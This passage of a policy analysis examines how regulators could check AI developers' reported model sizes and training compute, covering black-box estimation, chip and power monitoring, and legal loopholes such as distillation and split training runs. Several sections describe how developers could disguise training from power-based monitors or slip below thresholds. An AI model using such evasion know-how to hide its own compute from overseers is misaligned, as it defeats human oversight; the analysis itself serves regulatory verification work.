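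Retrieval doesn't seem to have affected Li's results much so far. No model scored above about 28% on the most obscure tier, and a model with a good search engine should have scored higher. Deliberately slowing a model would make it look larger, so it wouldn't help a developer understate the model's size.

All the methods rest on the assumption that nobody is trying to defeat them. Nikolić does not claim that his bounds would hold against a deliberate effort to remove famous texts from a model's memory. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026), which tests whether outsiders can recognise related models from the token counts that services report, notes that a dishonest service could rewrite those counts. A regulator can reduce the risk by using several methods and keeping its questions secret. Li's procedure can produce a new set of questions in a few hours.

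### Which false reports would stand out

If an outsider's estimate were never off by more than 53%, the estimate for a model with 200 billion parameters would fall between 94 billion and 306 billion. The range for NightVision could be wider, because 53% was its average error and it was tested only on models with up to 30 billion parameters.

| Developer reports | Estimates that would fit the report | Would the false report stand out? |
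|---|---|---|
| 180 billion | 85–275 billion | Only if the estimate is above 275 billion |
| 100 billion | 47–153 billion | Only if the estimate is above 153 billion |
| 60 billion | 28–92 billion | Yes |

For a report, R, to stand out every time, the lowest possible estimate of the true size, T, has to exceed the highest one that would fit the report:

0.47T > 1.53R

R therefore has to be less than about 31% of T. With the 65% error that NightVision had without outside help, R would have to be below about 21% of T. Even a developer that reported half its true parameter count might go unnoticed.

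The obscure-facts quiz has similar limits. If its errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, a regulator that flagged every reported size outside the quiz's 90% interval would catch about 95% of developers that reported a tenth of their model's true size, but only about 25% of those that reported half.

The quiz could catch one likely mistake, reporting a model's active parameter count as its total. If DeepSeek had reported 37 billion parameters for V3, the discrepancy would have been obvious, since Li's first version estimated 589 billion and Sturb and LawrenceC's correction gave 564 billion. A false figure closer to the true total would be much harder to spot.

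### From size to training compute

Outsiders who estimate a closed model's size still learn little about whether its training passed a compute threshold. To estimate training compute, they also need the number of training tokens, which is usually secret, and the active parameter count. Using DeepSeek V4-Pro's total parameter count instead of its active count would overestimate its pre-training compute 33-fold.

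Later training adds to the uncertainty. Pre-training made up 90% to 99% of total training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, but developers now also use a lot of compute for distillation, synthetic data and reasoning. Outsiders can't infer this additional compute from the size of the finished model.

Anthropic has corrected an outside estimate at least once. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, had written that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to Willison (2025), Anthropic then told Mollick that this was wrong and that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. IT之家 reported that many of the 2026 Claude models that Jared Kaplan placed below 10^26 FLOP had taken far less.

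The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a model it identifies as probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. Kaplan's statement doesn't disprove this, because he said only "most" models. Mythos could well be an exception, since a commentator quoted in *AI 162 visions of Mythos* described it as larger and more expensive than Opus after a leak of company documents. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the estimate is right.

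### Recognising the same model

Outsiders are better at telling whether two services run the same model than at measuring a model's size. Li compares the wrong answers that models give to obscure questions. Independently trained models almost never invent the same wrong answer, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so on 56% of the questions that both got wrong. The rate was below 10% between each version and the next from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which suggests separate training runs.

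The EU treats all versions from one pre-training run as a single model, so if OpenAI listed GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 as versions of one model, these results would give the AI Office reason to ask why. The office couldn't conclude that the filing was false, because the comparisons rest on only 11 to 48 questions each and Li can't distinguish a new run from heavy retraining of an old model. The results for Claude Opus also point to retraining between versions 4.5 and 4.7, which casts some doubt on the guess that Opus 4.8 comes from the same run as Opus 4.0.

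The evidence is stronger when there is a known model for comparison. Li cites a study by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, who tested 31 services that claimed to run Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave outputs measurably different from those of Meta's own weights. An auditor could use the same kind of test to compare a developer's file with its public service.

### Using an estimate to choose audits

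Suppose a regulator receives 100 reports, five of which understate the model's size tenfold. The obscure-facts quiz would flag nearly all of the five. It would also flag about one in ten of the 95 honest reports, because a 90% interval misses the true size 10% of the time. Of the 14 or so flagged reports, only about a third would be false.

Fining companies just because they were flagged would usually punish honest ones. But auditing the 14 flagged companies would find nearly all the false reports for about a seventh of the cost of auditing everyone. Black-box estimates are good enough for choosing whom to audit, especially if the regulator starts with companies for which two unrelated methods disagree with the report in the same direction. The regulator should also audit some unflagged companies at random, since a report that is wrong by a factor of two would usually not be flagged.

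The regulator should first ask for an explanation, because an odd result may have an innocent cause, such as a search tool or a cautious refusal policy. If the explanation is unconvincing, an auditor can count the stored parameters directly, and that count can serve as evidence of a violation.

The EU's AI Office already has the power to request documentation, so it could follow up a suspicious estimate immediately. The US state regulators receive no parameter count to check against an estimate.

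## How chips and data centres can reveal training runs

Training a model above a reporting threshold takes thousands of chips and usually months. Somebody has to sell or rent out those chips, and house, power and cool them. A regulator can collect much of the evidence of this activity from chip makers, cloud companies and utilities instead of the developer. The evidence helps the regulator work out training compute, which outsiders can barely estimate from a model's answers.

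### The physical scale of a large run

An NVIDIA H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its 16-bit peak. At 40% utilisation, a run at the US states' threshold takes

10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 69 million chip-hours. The table compares this with a run at the EU's threshold for systemic risk, assuming that each chip draws about a kilowatt, including its share of the server, and rents for $2 an hour.

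| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 6.9 million | 69 million |
| Chips needed to finish in 100 days | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| Power | 2.9 megawatts | 29 megawatts |
| Rent | $14 million | $139 million |

NVIDIA's newer chips are more than twice as fast, so the number needed is falling.

Chip sales show who could have done such a run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners, and 29,000 chips is less than 1% of these. Sales records can therefore be used to list the likely developers, but they are poor evidence for ruling out anyone else.

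Buildings are easier to find, down to a certain size. A data centre that draws 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1 megawatt, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a supermarket. One satellite-image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. A 100-day training run at the states' threshold would draw well over 10 megawatts, but one at the EU's threshold would draw far less.

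Regulators enforcing a reporting law rarely have to search for secret buildings, because the companies it covers are well known and mostly advertise their data centres. It is harder to find out what the chips inside have been used for.

### Seven kinds of hardware evidence

The table lists seven ways of collecting evidence, roughly from least to most intrusive. Most of the readiness ratings follow *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which assessed 20 mechanisms in April on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

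| Method | What goes in | What it can establish | What the developer gives away | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of large clusters | Owner, location, number and type of chips | Who could train a large model, and how quickly | Very little | Usable now |
| Reports by cloud providers | Customer, chip-hours, networking | The most compute a customer could have used there | Its spending on compute | Usable now |
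| Chip tracking | Serial numbers, sales records, signal delays | Where the chips are | The location of its sites | Near-term |
| Inspection | Access to the building and its inventory | That the declared chips are there and working | The layout of its data centres | Usable now |
| Network monitoring | Fingerprints or samples of data traffic | That declared work accounts for the traffic | Possibly code and data | Needs development |
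| On-chip records | Signed counts of operations, and hashes of weights | How much work each chip did, and on which model | Only totals, if the design is sound | Needs research |
| Re-running training samples | Weights, data and code for random parts of a run | That the logged training took place | All three, inside a secured cluster | Needs research |

#### Registration and cloud records

Executive Order 14110 required reports on models and on computing clusters with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second and networking above 100 gigabits a second. Reaching that speed takes 100,000 chips of the kind used in the calculation above. A cluster just under the limit could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days, so the cluster reports would have been little use for checking the model reports. The EU and state laws have no equivalent requirement.

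A new rule could apply to clusters from 10^18 operations a second, or about 1,000 chips. A cluster of that size would need 289 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten list three treaty proposals with thresholds as low or lower: two would require licences from 10^17 and 10^18 operations a second, and the third would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s.

Cloud providers already keep billing records of which type of chips each customer rents, for how many hours, and how the chips are networked. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. At 40% utilisation, a provider could send its first warning at 3.5 million H100-hours, halfway to the EU's threshold.

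The total is only an upper limit on training, and it covers one provider. A regulator would have to combine reports from several providers, and Google, which trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, would have to report on itself. Auditors could check a sample of the reports against allocation and billing logs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) considers such audits feasible within about a year and rates their effectiveness as medium.

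#### Tracking and inspecting chips

A chip registry tracks each chip from the factory to the data centre to the scrapyard. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory, so a registry could begin with those companies' production records, but keeping it accurate after chips are resold is harder.

Software could help by checking a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and not invasive, though it can't locate a chip that is switched off.

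Inspectors can check serial numbers in person, but they also need to check that the machines work. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers, while one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to stage.

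For a reporting law, visits are most useful for confirming the number of chips. If an auditor working from company records has used the wrong number, every later calculation will be wrong too.

#### Monitoring the network

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device at the edge of a data centre that hashes all the traffic in and out and records the time. The hashes reveal nothing about the content. If an inspector later asks about a particular hour, the operator has to produce data that match the recorded hashes and show that its declared work accounts for that data. A secretly trained model is of little use until its weights or its answers leave the building, and neither would match the declared work.

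The device exists only as a schematic design. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, because chips constantly exchange results during training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that manufacturers would have to redesign some of the fastest connections to fit the taps. The operator would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key, which a company worried about theft would be reluctant to do.

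#### Records made by the chips

The most direct evidence would be a count of operations that each chip keeps and signs with a key its operator can't read. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory use, but NVIDIA built them to find software faults, and an operator who controls the firmware could probably interfere with them. One proposed design adds 10,000 small security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each. Together they would equal 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, so a chip of that size would have room for them.

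Time is a bigger problem. Ansari cites an estimate that the new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work had started in April 2026, the counts would be widely available between late 2031 and 2034. Baker and colleagues also doubt that existing chips are secure enough. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Replacing 4 million H100s with something better would cost about $120 billion.

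#### Re-running part of the training

An auditor who tests a training log by repeating the training between saved copies of the weights doesn't have to repeat the whole run. If a developer has falsified a share f of the stretches, the chance of catching at least one by checking k of them at random is

1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 operations into 1,000 equal stretches and falsifies 100 of them. Checking 29 stretches at random gives a 95% chance of finding a false one. This takes about 2 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour costs $4 million, or about 3% of the run's $139 million cost.

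The results never match exactly, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The test has to allow some difference, and researchers have found ways to use such allowances to pass off work that nobody did. Ansari therefore lists this method among those that still need research.

A developer near a threshold may instead be tempted to leave out work that it did. If the log understates the training between two saved copies, an auditor who re-runs the logged training from the first copy won't reproduce the second. Re-running won't reveal a separate run, or synthetic data that the developer generated on other machines. To detect those, the auditor has to account for the rest of the chip-hours.

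### Domestic laws and treaties

Most of this research is about treaties. Baker and colleagues wanted methods that would work even against a state determined to hide a violation. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features on the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They conclude that all six could eventually provide meaningful evidence, but that a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until research has made much more progress.

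Domestic regulators have an easier task. They can demand documents, fine a company and question its suppliers. Ansari distinguishes commercial companies, which might alter firmware or disguise their workloads, from states that could take chips apart in a laboratory or plant a flaw at the factory. Existing security techniques can in principle counter the companies' methods.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of treaty proposals. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and seven include on-site inspectors. Only three include re-running declared work, and two include identity checks by compute providers. They conclude that finding hidden data centres is the part most likely to fail as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape notice if a state tried hard enough to hide it.

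Hidden data centres matter less for a law about known companies, because OpenAI or Google would be unlikely to hide a 29-megawatt data centre from its own accountants. Registration, cloud reports and inspection already suit a domestic reporting law. Re-running could soon suit one too, because an auditor with legal powers can supervise the test on the developer's own computers and doesn't need a neutral cluster that two rival governments both trust. A regulator can mostly get the figure it needs from invoices, so network taps and new chips would be an expensive way to check it.

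No hardware method will find all the research that makes a threshold obsolete. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

### Why hardware evidence gives a ceiling and not a size

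A regulator that wants a model's parameter count has to examine the model itself. Chip-hours limit how much training could have happened, but they don't determine the model's size, because a small model trained on more data can take as much compute as a large one. The total parameter count is even less certain for mixture-of-experts models, because experts that are inactive for a given token add parameters but no computation. Memory sets an upper limit, but a very high one, since 29,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each could hold more than 1,000 trillion parameters at two bytes apiece.

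Even the ceiling is loose if the only evidence is electricity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

power = r × F + P₀

F is the number of operations a second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is everything else, such as idle chips and cooling. The trouble is that r varies with the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values being multiplied, and a power meter can't show any of these. An inspector has to allow for the possibility that the declared work was expensive. If it was actually cheap, the energy left over could have paid for undeclared work. Ignoring the variation in P₀, the most that could be hidden is

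hidden operations = declared operations × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

where r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible costs of a declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest cost of a hidden one. Hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues took these measurements on NVIDIA A100s and expressed the hidden work as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format. In the worst case, the share was 116%, because hidden work could use a faster format than the declared one. A schedule they tested hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% when the inspector could also re-run the declared work under known conditions and other restrictions applied.

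The cluster of 29,000 chips could perform 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at full speed. If the A100 results applied to this cluster, 41% of that total would be 1.0 × 10^26 operations, enough for a whole training run at the states' threshold. Even 5.9% would be 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold. A power meter can therefore help check a developer's account of its chips, but it is a poor substitute for that account.

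### Telling training from serving

The same chips can train a model and later answer customers' questions. In April, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether software could distinguish the two uses when the operator was trying to disguise them. Researchers have since published several such tests.

Training can reveal itself through its regular rhythm, since the weights are updated after each batch of text. In a large run, the chips also pause to exchange results, so the power drawn by the whole data centre rises and falls about once a second. Serving many customers at once does not produce this regular pattern.

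Training is easy to distinguish from other work when nobody hides it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy in identifying training on nine types of chip, using nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including temperature, memory use and power. But an operator who controls the software could falsify those readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a way around this problem, a separate sensor clamped around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200. A classifier using the sensor's data separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before.

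Disguised training is harder to detect. Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult cases. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, and the most effective one lowered detection to between 48% and 88%. Adding a test for the brief dip in power during a weight update raised it to at least 98%. The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%, which would stretch a 100-day run to between 139 and 326 days, a delay that would matter to a developer racing its competitors.

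Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that records what permitted work looks like and flags anything else. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary serving, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 29,000 chips would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour. This rate is based on a single alarm, so the true rate could be much higher or lower, but a regulator would have to look for patterns across many chips.

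The method also depends on recordings that nobody has tampered with. When Kimpson added training to the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, so that it made up about 5% of the total, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of the failure. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips run during the recording.

A sensor on every chip may be unnecessary. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that looks for the once-a-second rhythm in a whole facility's power supply, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, that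 disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. The results are encouraging for such a cheap instrument, but the power data came from a simulation, and other machinery with a similar cycle could cause false alarms.

Reinforcement learning poses a more basic difficulty because the model spends much of this stage writing attempts at problems, which looks on a chip like serving customers. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings and Kimpson's tests both identify training by its weight updates. The EU's rules appear to count the attempts as training compute, so even a perfect classifier that relies on weight updates could miss most of the compute in a large reinforcement learning run. Generating synthetic data raises the same problem.

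An auditor can also check how much of the computing reported as serving was used for customers. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the auditor can estimate the operations customers' requests needed from the number of tokens billed, then convert that to chip-hours using the measured speed of the public service. If a developer reports 50 million chip-hours of serving and customers' use accounts for only 20 million, the developer should have to explain the other 30 million.

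## How models and deployments could be kept below the threshold

Chip and power records can expose training that a developer has left out of its report. They do not help if the report is complete and the total still falls below the threshold, either because the developer trained a smaller model or because the rule does not count some of the compute.

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It could lawfully train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead, and a regulator would have no reason to object unless the smaller model turned out to be just as dangerous. The company could also keep its original plan but arrange the work so that a quarter of the compute falls outside the legal definition. Lawmakers can then rewrite the definition. Or it could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and report 9 × 10^24. No definition can prevent false reporting,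 so regulators have to rely on audits and penalties.

A developer can lawfully stay below a threshold by training with less compute, but its model will be weaker. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, using a quarter less compute sets the developer back about two months. Cutting a run from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to just under the US states' threshold of 10^26 sets it back about eleven months. Exploiting a gap in a definition is more tempting, because the company keeps the full-strength model and pays mainly for lawyers.

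It is hard to say how often developers deliberately stay below a threshold. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulates hidden training runs but reports no actual case. Many Claude models fall below 10^26 FLOP, but efficient training explains that well enough, and Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold. None of this shows deliberate avoidance, so anyone who predicts it is inferring it from incentives. Avoidance might have gone undetected, though. In April 2026, Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on self-reported compute and had no independent technical way to detect circumvention.

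### Distilling a small model from a large one

EU providers don't have to count the compute used to train a parent model when they distil a smaller model from it. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses its outputs to train a small one with another 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The small model may have much of the large one's ability, but only the second figure counts towards its total, so it falls below the threshold of 10^25.

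The European Commission's guidelines close part of this gap by requiring providers to count the compute used to generate private training data. Suppose the parent has 250 billion active parameters, and the small model has 50 billion and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The parent uses about 5 × 10^11 FLOP to generate each token. If it generates 8 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens, that adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the small model's total to the threshold. If it generates fewer, the total stays below. If the developer discards half of what the parent generates, the total reaches the threshold with only 4 trillion generated tokens in the final dataset, because the discarded tokens also count.

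The result also depends on how the developer makes the small model. A provider that starts from existing weights has to count the compute used to produce them, so if the developer cut down the large model and retrained what was left, the total would be 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the finished product were almost identical. If the large model also served as the teacher, the exclusion for distillation would also seem to apply, and the guidelines don't settle which rule prevails.

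The gap matters most when the company doesn't release the parent model. A parent model on sale in the EU is itself over the threshold, so its provider has to notify the AI Office.

New York's original RAISE bill, as published by the New York State Senate, counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if its compute cost more than $5 million. At $2 per H100-hour, the small model in the example would cost about $8 million, but the bill would not have covered it because its parent was too small. The parent had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute. The legislature dropped the distillation clause in 2026. California's definition of a frontier model, in AGORA's copy of the law, does not mention distillation.

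The definition of distillation in the New York State Senate bill had two weaknesses. It covered "any supervised learning technique" that used a larger model to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. A developer that used the larger model to score answers during reinforcement learning could argue that this wasn't supervised learning. Almost any developer could also argue that its smaller model didn't have similar or equivalent capabilities.

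Counting the parent's compute in full would close the gap but heavily burden honest developers. If a company distilled ten phone-sized models from the parent in the example, all ten would be presumed to pose systemic risk. A start-up that trained on another company's outputs would need to know the parent's compute, which the other company probably keeps secret.

A better rule would require developers to name each parent model and report how many training tokens it generated. If a parent exceeds the threshold, the developer would test the small model, and the heavier duties would apply only if its scores came close to the parent's. Most large developers already run such tests, so the extra cost would be modest. The rule would still miss parents the developer doesn't know about, since text collected from the web now includes a lot of AI writing.

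### Splitting training into stages or between companies

A developer gains little by splitting a model's training into stages, because the EU's lifecycle rule treats later training by the same provider as part of the same model, and the state laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold. These rules mainly require honest developers to keep compute records as long as they go on changing a model.

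Splitting the work between companies is a more serious problem. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another continues the training with 4 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model under California's SB 53. But the statute defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to pass the threshold. Read literally, that definition covers neither company.

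The same could happen inside one corporate group. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer and its affiliates together, but its definition of a frontier developer doesn't combine their compute. A court might well refuse to let two subsidiaries escape this way, but the legislature could remove the doubt by adding "together with its affiliates" to the definition. This would create almost no extra work for honest companies, because a corporate group can easily add up its own compute.

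New York's wording is stronger than that of California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines "person" to include a joint venture, a syndicate or a "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies that plan a training run together would probably count as one developer. SB 53's list of definitions doesn't include "person", though a definition elsewhere in California law may apply.

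Partners who share responsibility need to know who files the report. Under the EU guidelines, the coordinator of a consortium is usually the provider, which is a sensible default, but the partners would have to share their compute figures with the coordinator, and some would object. Even New York's wording doesn't cover a company that buys a partly trained model from an unrelated developer and finishes training it, because the two never acted in concert. A rule that counted all the compute already used to train the weights, whoever owned them, would cover that case.

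### Building on another developer's model

An outside company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if its changes use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission chose a relative threshold because the same amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model. It expected few companies to reach the threshold at first. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

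| Original training compute | If the modifier knows the figure | If it can't know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 FLOP, no systemic risk | 2.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP, systemic risk | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

As the last row shows, a company could modify a very large model with ten times the compute that creates a presumption of systemic risk and still not be responsible for the result. Yet one reason the guidelines give for the rule is that the original provider can't foresee how such a change affects the risk. The Commission could close this gap by capping the threshold for all modifiers at the fallback of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour, that much compute costs about $4.6 million, so the change would affect very few small companies.

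There is another gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and an outsider adds 2.4 × 10^24. The total is 1.04 × 10^25, but the outsider used less than a third of the original compute and isn't a provider. The original provider isn't responsible for an outsider's changes either. This can happen whenever the original compute, C, is below the threshold but

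C + C/3 > 10^25

so C has to be above 7.5 × 10^24.

The Commission could treat an outside company as a provider whenever its changes take a model's total training compute past the threshold. That would be harsh on a company that spends $280,000 fine-tuning a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, because it would have the same duties as a frontier laboratory. It would be enough for the company to send the AI Office a short notice, and the office could then decide whether the modified model needs closer attention.

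Several outsiders could also modify a model in turn, each using less than a third of the compute used to make the version it received. After three rounds of 30%, the total would be more than twice the original training compute, yet none of them would count as a new provider. A regulator could prevent this by adding up the compute used for all modifications since the last version whose developer counted as a provider. Each company would then have to pass its compute figure to the next, which the EU's documentation form doesn't yet require. People who download a model from a public site and publish a modified copy may not know who modified it earlier, so this rule would work better for commercial deals than for hobbyists.

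A modifier that does become a provider has to document only its own changes. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties. Companies that build on the largest models therefore have the strongest reason to stay below a third.

### Training at several sites

A developer can also spread a training run over several sites. This doesn't change its duty to report, because the EU and state laws count a model's operations wherever they take place. But it could make an unreported run harder to notice, so Rahman assessed possible countermeasures in May 2026.

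One countermeasure is to require owners to register clusters above a set size, measured by memory as well as speed. The 2023 executive order and later proposals used speed alone, which leaves out slower chips with a lot of memory. Rahman would require registration of any cluster that exceeds either the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. In the simulation, the memory limit raised the cost of a hidden 10^25 FLOP run by about half, and the developer needed about five times as many sites to train an equally good model. Research workstations and single eight-chip servers would be exempt.

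Chip tracking is the other main proposal. Distributed training takes more chips than training in one place because it is less efficient, so a registry of chip owners and transfers would be more likely to include some of them. New chips could also confirm their locations automatically. Many chips already in use can't do this, and owners can't add the feature, so older hardware would remain a weak point for years.

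Large purchases leave financial records. Rahman compares a split cluster to a bank customer who divides a cash deposit to stay under the reporting limit, which money-laundering investigators already look for. Inspectors could also visit suspected sites at short notice, as American and Russian inspectors did at each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. A hidden network needs more staff than a single data centre, and any employee might report it. Rahman rejects limiting internet speeds as far too burdensome, and monitoring internet traffic as easy to get around.

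These proposals are responses to a possible international ban on large training runs. Registering every 16-chip cluster seems excessive for a domestic reporting law, since a university department could easily own one. The threshold of about 1,000 chips suggested earlier, with a matching memory limit of 80 terabytes, would be easier to justify. Rahman considers the extra cost of distributed training unattractive at present, and a company that only wants to avoid filing a report has much less reason to pay it than one facing a ban.

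Cluster thresholds, like compute thresholds, become less effective as training gets more efficient. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model, registering clusters would no longer help.

### Keeping the strongest model for internal use

A reporting duty that begins at release doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for internal use. Such use matters more now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories.

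EU rules cover some internal use of models. According to the European Commission, a company places a model on the market if it uses the model in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. A model that decides insurance claims would clearly qualify. A model that only helps to design the next model might not, because the AI Act excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A model that writes the code for a company's products falls somewhere in between. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites legal research that finds only narrow exceptions for internal use, but notes that nobody has worked out in detail how the duties would apply.

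The state laws define a frontier developer by training, so a company can be one without releasing anything. However, its transparency report is due only when it makes a model available to others. New York goes further by barring large frontier developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company and its owners, so the regulator learns little about the model from it. H.R. 8094 is weaker than either state's law because it covers only companies that let others use a model or provide services from it.

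Requiring the report at the first substantial internal use, as the model form does, would close this gap. A regulator could define that point as, for example, 100 billion tokens generated outside testing. A company whose 1,000 employees each used 10 million tokens a day would reach this in ten days. The main drawback for honest developers is that they would have to report models they may never sell, which could reveal their plans if the filings leaked. Companies could also disagree with the regulator about when testing becomes use.

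### More computation per answer and several models in one product

Without further training, a developer can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Ansari surveyed three threshold regimes, in the EU, the US and the UK, and found that none attached any duty to this extra computation. As an illustration rather than a measurement, Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a simple model might need only 10^24 in one that does more work per answer. OpenAI's reasoning models show that the effect is large.

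Ansari also cites earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to stay below a training threshold. Three start from existing weights: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and enlarging an existing model. Rules that count the earlier compute can address these three, but not the fourth, which is to use more computation per answer, because it requires no additional training.

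Developers have good reasons to use this method, and a rule that discouraged it would be a mistake. It would be better to test each model at the highest setting the developer sells or uses internally. This need not be expensive, since the arithmetic for a million tokens costs about 28 cents for a model with 100 billion active parameters. A test of 1,000 questions with 10 million tokens each would cost about $2,800, or $28,000 if generating the answers were ten times less efficient.

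Customers with larger budgets than the testers could still get more out of the model. Barnett points out that if dangerous abilities require a lot of computation per answer, only large clusters may be able to provide it, and a regulator that registers clusters would know where those are.

A product can also combine several models. Suppose a developer trains three specialists with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each and sells them as one assistant. If each can answer alone, they count as three models, all below the EU's threshold, even though training them took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in total. If the developer merged their weights, all the compute would count toward the merged model.

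One solution is to add up the compute of all the models that a developer trains for use in the same product. The rule should count only the developer's own models. Otherwise, a start-up that passed questions to five laboratories' models would exceed the threshold without training anything. The rule would still cover some harmless products, such as one that combined a chatbot with an unrelated image generator, so developers should be able to show that the models don't make each other more capable. Customers could also build similar combinations from separate services, and a count based on a developer's products would miss those.

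### Open-source exemptions

In the EU, providers of open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so it applies mainly to models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission interprets the conditions strictly. The weights must be public, and the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A developer can't claim the exemption if it limits the licence to research, requires companies with many users to pay, or offers the model only on its own website with advertisements.

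These conditions make the exemption unattractive to a company that wants to sell its model, but a developer can still sell optional services, including "premium versions of the model" with advanced features. If the premium version comes from the same pre-training run as the free one, the two are a single model under the lifecycle rule, and the developer could argue that the exemption covers both. The Commission should limit the exemption to versions with public weights. Developers who sell a closed version would then have to document it, as any other company must.

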